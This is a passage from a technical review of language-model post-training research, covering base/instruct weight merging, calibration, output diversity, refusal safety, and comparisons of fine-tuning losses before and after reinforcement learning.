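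The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B, merged with SLERP. The weight is the instruct model's share, and ECE is measured on MMLU-Pro. The MATH column uses only the hardest problems.

| Instruct weight | MMLU-Pro | ECE | IFEval | MATH | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
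| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.40 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between alignment and calibration. Their MMLU-Pro results support this, since an equal-weight average of the base and instruct models is more accurate than either one and has half the instruct model's calibration error. But the averaged model also loses 30 points on IFEval and 13 on MATH, which would make it a poor assistant. The paper's chart of IFEval against calibration error shows this trade-off, so the conclusion holds only for accuracy and calibration on knowledge and reasoning tests.

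A weight of 0.9 looks more practical for this model because it lowers the IFEval score by only one point. Other models lose more points at the same setting.

| Model | IFEval, instruct | IFEval, weight 0.9 | ECE, instruct | ECE, weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 60.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.6 | 77.6 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 56.8 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
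| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0 | 39.2 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Some of the IFEval scores look unreliable. It would be surprising if a 10% share of the base model really lowered Llama's score by 34 points. At a weight of 0.6, Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.4 on IFEval when merged with SLERP but 32.7 when merged linearly, although the two merges were within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. A difference in evaluation settings, such as whether the prompt used the chat template, could produce gaps like these. Light merging may therefore hurt performance less than the table suggests.

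Merged at a weight of 0.9, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the largest model in the experiment, matched the instruct model on MATH and scored two points higher on MMLU-Pro. Hu and colleagues argue that merging works better for larger models, since the best merges of the two larger Gemma models beat their instruct versions by more than four points on MMLU-Pro, while the smaller ones gained little. Their Qwen results don't follow this pattern, as the 3-billion-parameter model gained five points and the 7-billion-parameter model less than three.

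Extrapolating beyond the instruct model's weights does not help. At an interpolation weight of 2, Gemma 3 12B scored 10.3 on IFEval and close to chance on MMLU-Pro, and its calibration was even worse than the instruct model's.

Merging can also replace label smoothing as a way to regain calibration, and it works on models that someone else has trained. Tuning the temperature is even simpler, but Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task, cannot change which option ranks first and cannot improve open-ended answers. They did not run temperature scaling as a baseline. The first two objections are sound, but the third needs testing because a higher temperature might also increase the number of distinct answers.

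### What happens to diversity

Hu and colleagues tested merges of the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B on open-ended prompts from a curated part of NoveltyBench. The instruct model's answers were repetitive, and the base model's were diffuse. Some merges of the two scored high on both utility and distinctness. This is the most direct evidence that averaging with the base model makes chat answers more varied without making them worse, but it covers only one model and relies on an automatic scorer.

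In a second test, models predicted how groups of people would distribute their answers to survey questions and similar tasks. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the instruct model and 7.7 for the base model. This supports the idea that merging restores useful uncertainty, since random variety would not bring a model's predictions closer to human answers.

### The effect on safety

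Base models rarely refuse requests, so merging an instruct model with its base model risks weakening its refusals. The logit approximation gives a rough estimate of this risk. Suppose the instruct model refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time, the base model refuses it 5% of the time, and the first token determines whether the response is a refusal. With a weight of 0.9 on the instruct model, the merged model would comply 0.3% of the time. With equal weights, it would comply 12% of the time, and the chance of it complying at least once in twenty attempts would be 92%.

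The measured change is more abrupt. When the weight drops from 1 to 0.9, Gemma's ToxiGen score falls by 28 points and Qwen2.5 7B's falls from 82.8 to 58.1. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic generation, but the standard version in the evaluation software they used has the model judge whether a statement is hateful. Gemma's score stays within 0.1 points of 43.2 from the base model to the equal average, as it would if the model gave nearly every statement the same answer. The scores therefore reflect a change in behaviour but don't measure how often a merged model would comply with a harmful request.

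The other test, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Scores changed by only a few points, but the test doesn't measure whether a model will agree to explain the dangerous facts it knows.

Hu and colleagues respond to the safety concern by calling the base model a "safety floor". They argue that because anyone can already download the base, a merge adds no new risk and is at least as safe as the base alone. Their results don't quite support this, since every Qwen merge scored slightly worse than the base on ToxiGen and most scored slightly worse on WMDP. A merge may also be more useful to an attacker, because it follows instructions far better than the base. The argument also doesn't help a company that replaces its instruct model with a merge, since its users would compare the merge with the instruct model. Hu and colleagues do advise rigorous safety testing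 before deployment.

### Replacing layers instead of averaging them

Interpolating with a single weight mixes every layer in the same proportion, although layers have different functions. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) instead used different averaging weights for different parts of the network, chosen to maximise an alignment reward. This improved the balance between reward and forgetting in 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, but the method was designed to preserve abilities, not output diversity.

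Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replace a whole block of layers in the post-trained model with the base model's layers and leave the rest unchanged. To choose the block, they use forty prompts that ask for a random digit or letter from a stated range, and measure how much of the first token's probability falls on valid answers and how evenly it is spread. Among blocks that keep at least 90% of the post-trained model's probability on valid answers, they pick the one with the highest entropy. Trying every block takes up to an hour on one processor.

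The table shows the average change from the post-trained model on poems, stories and jokes for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The team used the same test to choose the averaging weight.

| Method | Variety of meaning | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a block of layers | +42.5% | −2.1% |
| Averaging all weights | +27.3% | −6.0% |

On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US national park, the restored models covered 169.5% more of the correct answers and lost 1.8% in precision. The advantage persisted when all models ran at a temperature of 1.5.

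Their maths result is less convincing. Pass@k rose at every $k$ from 1 to 64, but they tested only problems that the post-trained model had failed with greedy decoding, and this selection favours any other model.

In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) join the lower layers of the aligned model to the upper layers of its base. They expected upper layers to matter more for variety of meaning and lower layers for variety of wording. They tried every joining point in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and drew ten outputs for each of 500 prompts in four tasks.

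As more layers came from the aligned model, variety of meaning moved from the base model's level towards the aligned model's. Some merges had more varied wording than either parent. Sumita and colleagues also compared merging with varying the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, and merging gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality in most settings. For Qwen2.5, however, running the base model at different temperatures balanced quality and variety of meaning about as well.

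Two choices limit how well the experiment's results apply to chat models. Every model received plain text without a chat template, which probably explains why the aligned Qwen model produced worse translations and summaries than its base. The team also measured quality only on translation and summarisation, where users want little variation in meaning. So the unusually varied wording in the stories could be creative or could mean that the joined layers don't work well together.

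The two studies seem to disagree about the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues report that restoring the last layers can lower precision, especially for Qwen, but their printed settings contradict this. The block they chose for Qwen, layers 12 to 27 counting from zero, is the last 16 of the model's 28 layers. Their comparison also restored the last 16 layers, so the two should have scored identically, and at least one setting must be wrong. For Llama and Gemma, the best blocks were in the middle and covered 6 of 32 layers and 11 of 42, respectively.

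Neither study measured safety, though Sumita and colleagues warn that taking upper layers from the base model may weaken it. The results come from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the best block may differ in larger models.

### Merging to protect refusals

Merging can also make a fine-tuned model safer when one of the merged models already behaves safely. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) fine-tunes an aligned model on a new task, then averages its weights with those of the original. This reduced the loss of safety that fine-tuning usually causes while preserving performance on the task. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), describes other methods that use merging to reverse such losses.

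*SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with a safety-aligned model. In tests on four language models, it balanced safety and task performance better than the other defences. It needs an additional model fine-tuned on a small amount of public safety data, which developers can reuse across tasks.

These methods preserve refusals because they pull the weights towards a model that refuses. Averaging with a base model pulls the other way.

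An early SFT checkpoint might offer a compromise because, if the demonstrations include refusals, the model may have learned many of them by the end of the first epoch, while its other answers are still varied. Dang and colleagues tested only maths, so we don't know whether their averaged models would refuse as reliably as the final checkpoint. Testing this by sampling both models repeatedly on harmful requests would take little compute.

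## Comparisons of the losses before and after reinforcement learning

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, so they care more about the model's final score than its score after SFT. A loss that slightly lowers accuracy at first may still lead to a higher final score if it preserves more varied outputs for reinforcement learning to learn from. Three groups have each tested this by fine-tuning the same model with different losses and then running the same reinforcement learning on each fine-tuned version.

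### What reinforcement learning does with equally good answers

The theoretical case for starting from a diverse model comes from the simplified bandit problem that Dang and colleagues used to show that reinforcement learning doesn't restore lost variety. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Here, $K$ good answers each earn 1 and one bad answer earns 0. Each answer has its own logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

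Without a KL penalty, and with a small enough learning rate, one good answer ends up with all the probability. Under REINFORCE, the average change to the logit of a good answer is

$$\eta\, p_i\, b$$

where $p_i$ is its probability and $b$ is the probability of the bad answer. The likelier of two good answers therefore gains more. This average push fades as the bad answer disappears, but REINFORCE keeps reinforcing whichever good answer it happens to sample, and the random drift eventually leaves only one.

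A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the starting model changes the result. If REINFORCE converges, each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. The good answers all have the same reward, so their relative probabilities don't change. The table shows an example with $\beta = 0.25$.

| | Start | End, no penalty | End, KL penalty |
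|---|---|---|---|
| Good method A | 60% | 100% or 0% | 74.7% |
| Good method B | 20% | 0% or 100% | 24.9% |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 0% | 0.5% |

The theoretical model is much simpler than real training. It has a single prompt, treats each complete answer as a separate option and assumes that training runs forever. GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is right, so in this setting its drift becomes very slow once wrong answers are rare. A run of a few hundred steps may stop long before the collapse the theorem describes. The KL result covers only REINFORCE.

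### Five losses from one base model

Wang and colleagues compared cross-entropy, GEM, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), Proximal SFT and their own CurioSFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They fine-tuned the model with each method for three epochs on 46,000 maths problems, then ran 500 steps of GRPO on the same dataset with no KL penalty. Each step used 128 problems with eight sampled answers per problem, for a total of 512,000 answers per starting model.

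The maths columns average six benchmarks, and the last two columns average GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge.

| Loss | Entropy after SFT (nats) | Maths after SFT | Maths after RL | Other tests after SFT | Other tests after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 59.4 |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4 | 54.4 | 53.0 | 59.8 |
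| Proximal SFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 61.1 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 61.7 |

All four alternatives finished above cross-entropy in maths, and CurioSFT led by five points. SFT helped even with cross-entropy, since GRPO applied directly to the base model reached only 47.3. CurioSFT also beat three methods that mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning instead of training in two stages. The best of these scored 54.8.

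Entropy predicts the final ranking poorly. GEM had by far the highest entropy but came third, and Proximal SFT finished three points above cross-entropy with almost the same entropy. Across the five losses, the final maths score has a correlation of 0.37 with entropy and 0.97 with the maths score after SFT. Five losses are too few to establish a rule, but the results do not show that CurioSFT finished first because of its diversity, since it was already the most accurate model before reinforcement learning.

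GEM led cross-entropy by 2.4 points on the other tests before reinforcement learning, but by only 0.1 points afterward. GEM may have protected knowledge during SFT, but the cross-entropy model caught up.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison between cross-entropy and CurioSFT on two more models. After reinforcement learning, CurioSFT led by 2.3 points on Qwen3-4B-Base (54.0 against 51.7) and by 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (37.1 against 35.1). Both leads are less than half the size of CurioSFT's lead in the main result.

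### The same test on instruction-tuned models

Chen, Liu and Meng fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 20,000 examples each, then ran GRPO on 2,069 maths problems. The scores are averages over eight maths benchmarks. The last column shows the Self-BLEU overlap between the Llama model's answers to AIME problems after SFT. Lower overlap means the answers are more varied.

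| Loss | Qwen after SFT | Qwen after RL | Llama after SFT | Llama after RL | Llama Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3 | 56.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| GEM | 40.9 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 38.5 |
| DFT | 54.2 | 55.4 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 51.3 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 | 57.2 | 22.0 | 37.7 | 35.6 |

SED-SFT, the paper's own method, produced the most varied answers and scored highest on both models after reinforcement learning. DFT produced the least varied answers, and it scored highest after SFT but lowest after reinforcement learning. GEM's answers were also more varied than those of the cross-entropy model, but its final score on Llama was three points lower than that model's, so more varied wording was not enough to produce a better final model.

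The gap between GEM and cross-entropy on Qwen is too small to count against GEM. GEM scored higher on four of the eight benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, and fell behind mainly on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which are both small sets of competition problems. The Llama result is stronger evidence against GEM, because GEM scored lower on seven of the eight benchmarks.

SED-SFT's lead also calls for caution because Chen and colleagues sampled only one answer per problem on five of the benchmarks. On one of these, a set of Chinese university entrance exam questions, removing the method's selection rule lowered Llama's final score from 53.0 to 41.0, while its GSM8K score changed by about one point. Such a large drop on one test suggests that noise contributes to the averages.

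### Why the results for GEM differ

GEM finished 2.5 points above cross-entropy in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 0.5 and 3.0 points below it in Chen and colleagues'. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

A loss designed to preserve diversity has less to preserve when the starting model has already been through post-training. Fine-tuning can also damage such a model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 66.8% on MATH after SFT with cross-entropy and 83.9% after SFT with DFT. Reinforcement learning then raised the cross-entropy version to 85.8%. It is plausible that DFT left an already strong model mostly intact and that reinforcement learning repaired the damage done by the other losses. If so, the experiment mainly measures recovery, and diversity matters less. However, CurioSFT's lead was about as large on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as on Qwen3-4B-Base,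 so starting from an instruction-tuned model does not always remove the benefit.

The amount of SFT could also matter. Cross-entropy reduces a model's output diversity more as training continues, so GEM should help more in longer runs. Wang and colleagues used more than twice as many examples as Chen and colleagues. The number of epochs probably doesn't explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues followed the setup of the 2024 GEM experiments, which also ran for three epochs.

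Starting reinforcement learning from a model with diverse outputs helps only if the run includes enough sampling. Chen and colleagues' set of 2,069 problems fills only about eight batches of 256, so a longer run would have to repeat the same problems many times. They also chose problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved in some but not all of eight attempts. That selection suits the Qwen model, but many of the problems may have been too hard for the smaller Llama model to learn from.

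The scores after SFT don't support the idea that GEM loses accuracy at high sampling temperatures because it flattens the distribution. On the five benchmarks that Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, GEM averaged 55.5 on Qwen and cross-entropy averaged 55.7. The largest gap was on AMC 2023, sampled at a lower temperature of 0.7, where GEM scored 35.3 and cross-entropy scored 46.9.

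Each team's method ranked first in its own experiment, and GEM was a baseline in both. Chen and colleagues tried six settings of SED-SFT on Llama and reported the best as their main result. A similar search over GEM's $\beta$ might have changed its ranking. Neither paper reports repeated training runs for these comparisons, so chance could also explain some of the disagreement.

### A test with three random seeds

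Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, compared seven losses without reinforcement learning, but trained every model with three random seeds. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base for one epoch on UltraFeedback, the dataset in the main GEM experiment. Four of the losses have not appeared in the other comparisons:

- ASFT adds a KL penalty to DFT.
- EAFT gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain.
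- LP-SFT takes the base model's ten most likely tokens other than the demonstrated one and keeps their relative probabilities close to the base model's.
- SRP-SFT, the team's own method, uses the same ten tokens but adds a penalty only when the gap between two of their logits becomes smaller than it was in the base model.

The scores are averages over the three seeds, except for the untouched base model.

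| Training | Reasoning and knowledge (12 scores) | Code (4 scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.2 | 58.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 36.0 | 55.7 |
| GEM | 35.1 | 35.9 |
| DFT | 34.8 | 61.2 |
| ASFT | 38.5 | 67.0 |
| EAFT | 35.5 | 57.4 |
| LP-SFT | 43.1 | 66.2 |
| SRP-SFT | 45.0 | 69.5 |

GEM scored about 20 points lower than cross-entropy on code with every seed. In the run with the fullest results, GEM's pass@1 on HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests) was 22.9%, compared with 44.2% for cross-entropy, and its pass@4 was 46.3%, compared with 69.6%. This contradicts the original GEM experiments, in which single-sample code accuracy was unchanged and pass@100 rose.

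Sampling settings may matter more here. On four multiple-choice tests, which involve little or no sampling, GEM's average was within half a point of cross-entropy's. GEM was 6 points behind on MATH-500 at a temperature of 0.6, and about 20 points behind in pass@1 on code at a temperature of 0.8. The 2024 GEM code experiments used a temperature of 0.6 and discarded unlikely tokens. Training for one epoch also gives a model trained with cross-entropy less time to become overconfident, so GEM had less to correct. A 20-point gap is still surprisingly large, and could also come from an error in the GEM implementation.

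The results for LP-SFT and SRP-SFT suggest that preserving the right alternatives is more useful than preserving entropy. An original complaint about cross-entropy was that it erases distinctions between good and poor alternatives. Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured this on 998 held-out examples. Cross-entropy reversed the base model's ranking for 15.4% of the token pairs they checked, compared with 7.4% for LP-SFT and 5.7% for SRP-SFT.

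SRP-SFT had a sharper output distribution than LP-SFT but a higher pass@4 on MATH-500, 80.5% against 77.5%. To test whether sharpness explained SRP-SFT's lead, the team rescaled LP-SFT's logits to match SRP-SFT's average entropy, which closed just under half of the gap in single-attempt accuracy. A lower-entropy model can therefore solve more problems in four attempts if its remaining probability is on useful tokens.

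Across the three seeds, cross-entropy's code average ranged from 54.3 to 56.6 and DFT's from 58.4 to 63.7. Reinforcement learning adds to this variation, so a difference of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

The experiment used models of at most 4 billion parameters. *LP-SFT* (2026) reports that its method still outperforms standard SFT on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and that the method had the best overall pass@k among the losses tested on three smaller base models. The tests cover general instruction following, code and maths. These results are encouraging for larger models, but the paper does not compare the losses after reinforcement learning.

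### When the best SFT score misleads

DFT is the clearest example of why a high score after SFT can be a bad reason to choose a loss. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) ran another comparison with reinforcement learning. They trained two base models for one epoch on 100,000 maths problems, then applied DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability than decreases. The table combines their single-attempt accuracy with results from the other two studies.

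| Study and model | Cross-entropy: SFT → RL | DFT: SFT → RL |
|---|---|---|
| CurioSFT study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.5 → 53.7 | 48.4 → 54.4 |
| SED-SFT study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.3 → 56.0 | 54.2 → 55.4 |
| SED-SFT study, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.3 → 35.7 | 25.4 → 31.0 |
| PriFT study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.8 → 32.2 | 31.4 → 35.2 |
| PriFT study, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.2 → 42.7 | 36.4 → 39.6 |

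In four of the five cases, DFT was ahead after SFT but gained much less from reinforcement learning, and in three of those four it lost its lead entirely. In the fifth, Wang and colleagues' experiment, DFT had no lead after SFT, and the DFT model's entropy was close to the cross-entropy model's.

A model may gain little from reinforcement learning because it was already accurate, rather than because it had lost diversity. But high starting accuracy can't explain why, on Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that began with DFT had a pass@16 of 59.4% after reinforcement learning, compared with 70.2% for the model that began with cross-entropy.

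Wang, Salzmann and colleagues attribute the problem to a feedback loop in DFT's token weights. DFT weights each token by the model's current probability for it, so likely tokens receive larger updates, become more likely and then receive even larger weights. PriFT's simplest version keeps the weights fixed by taking them from the model before fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change alone raised pass@16 after SFT from 53.9% to 68.6% and single-attempt accuracy from 35.9% to 39.7%.

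The fixed weights also led to better single-attempt accuracy after reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the same version reached 46.2%, compared with 42.7% for cross-entropy. Both had a pass@16 of 70.2%. Before reinforcement learning, the PriFT version had led in pass@16 by almost nine points, so the cross-entropy model could regain most of the coverage that PriFT preserved.

SFT scores can also be misleading when comparing training data or training lengths, just as they can when comparing losses. Kang and colleagues found that training for eight epochs gave better SFT scores than training for two, but visibly worse scores after reinforcement learning. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, SFT scores kept rising for up to four epochs, while scores after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Training only on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly, because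 these were closest to what the model already wrote, but it led to lower final scores than training on a random selection.

Stopping early does not always help either. With the same number of training steps, one pass over a dataset usually did worse than two passes over half of it, both before and after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues suggest watching the loss on held-out solutions and ruling out any checkpoint that has both a higher held-out loss and lower accuracy than another.

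### Keeping or restoring diversity during reinforcement learning

The choice of SFT loss would matter less if reinforcement learning could restore lost diversity. The bandit shows this is possible in principle, because replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same weight makes each answer's final probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, whatever its starting probability. In the earlier example, methods A and B would each end at 49.5%.

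Real prompts, however, have far more than one wrong answer. With a million wrong answers, the same bonus would leave the two good methods with a combined probability of about 0.01%. A smaller bonus avoids this but does less to counter the random drift towards one answer. A good method with a probability of one in a million will also almost never appear among eight attempts, so it earns no reward.

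In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO removed nearly 90% of the starting entropy in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. DAPO's wider upper clipping limit helped preserve entropy, but in some runs entropy rose uncontrollably. Their method, REPO, increases the reward for unlikely tokens and reduces it for likely ones. It doubles the strength of this correction whenever entropy is below its starting level and halves it whenever entropy is above that level.

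They also found that a rounding error can cause some of the collapse. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, which on average makes a token's probability appear to have risen more than it has. Training then stops reinforcing correct but unlikely tokens too early. On AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps, fixing this error and switching to a more precise 16-bit format made entropy increase under DAPO instead of collapsing.

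Petrenko and colleagues tested whether entropy helps later learning by training the 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. Averaged over three seeds, models that had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task much less well than those trained with REPO. This is some of the best evidence that a narrow starting model holds back reinforcement learning, and it extends beyond maths. But the narrowing came from earlier reinforcement learning, not from SFT, so the result doesn't show which SFT loss to use.

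The choice of SFT loss still matters with these methods. Wang and colleagues used the same clipping limits as DAPO, and their final maths scores still differed by up to five points between SFT losses. In the PriFT experiment, DAPO raised pass@16 on Qwen3-8B-Base from 55.0% to 70.2% after ordinary SFT, above the untouched base model's 66.4%. After DFT, it raised pass@16 by only two points. How much reinforcement learning can recover evidently depends heavily on the starting model.

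REPO's target is the entropy measured at the start of reinforcement learning, so if SFT has already narrowed the model, REPO will hold its entropy near that lower level. A developer could set a higher target. Reinforcement learning has an advantage over SFT in this case because the reward can remove bad alternatives that the extra entropy brings in, but the advantage is much weaker on tasks without a reliable way to check answers. The comparisons of SFT losses after reinforcement learning also do not show how well the final models follow instructions, because they use maths and general-knowledge questions rather than tests such as IFEval.
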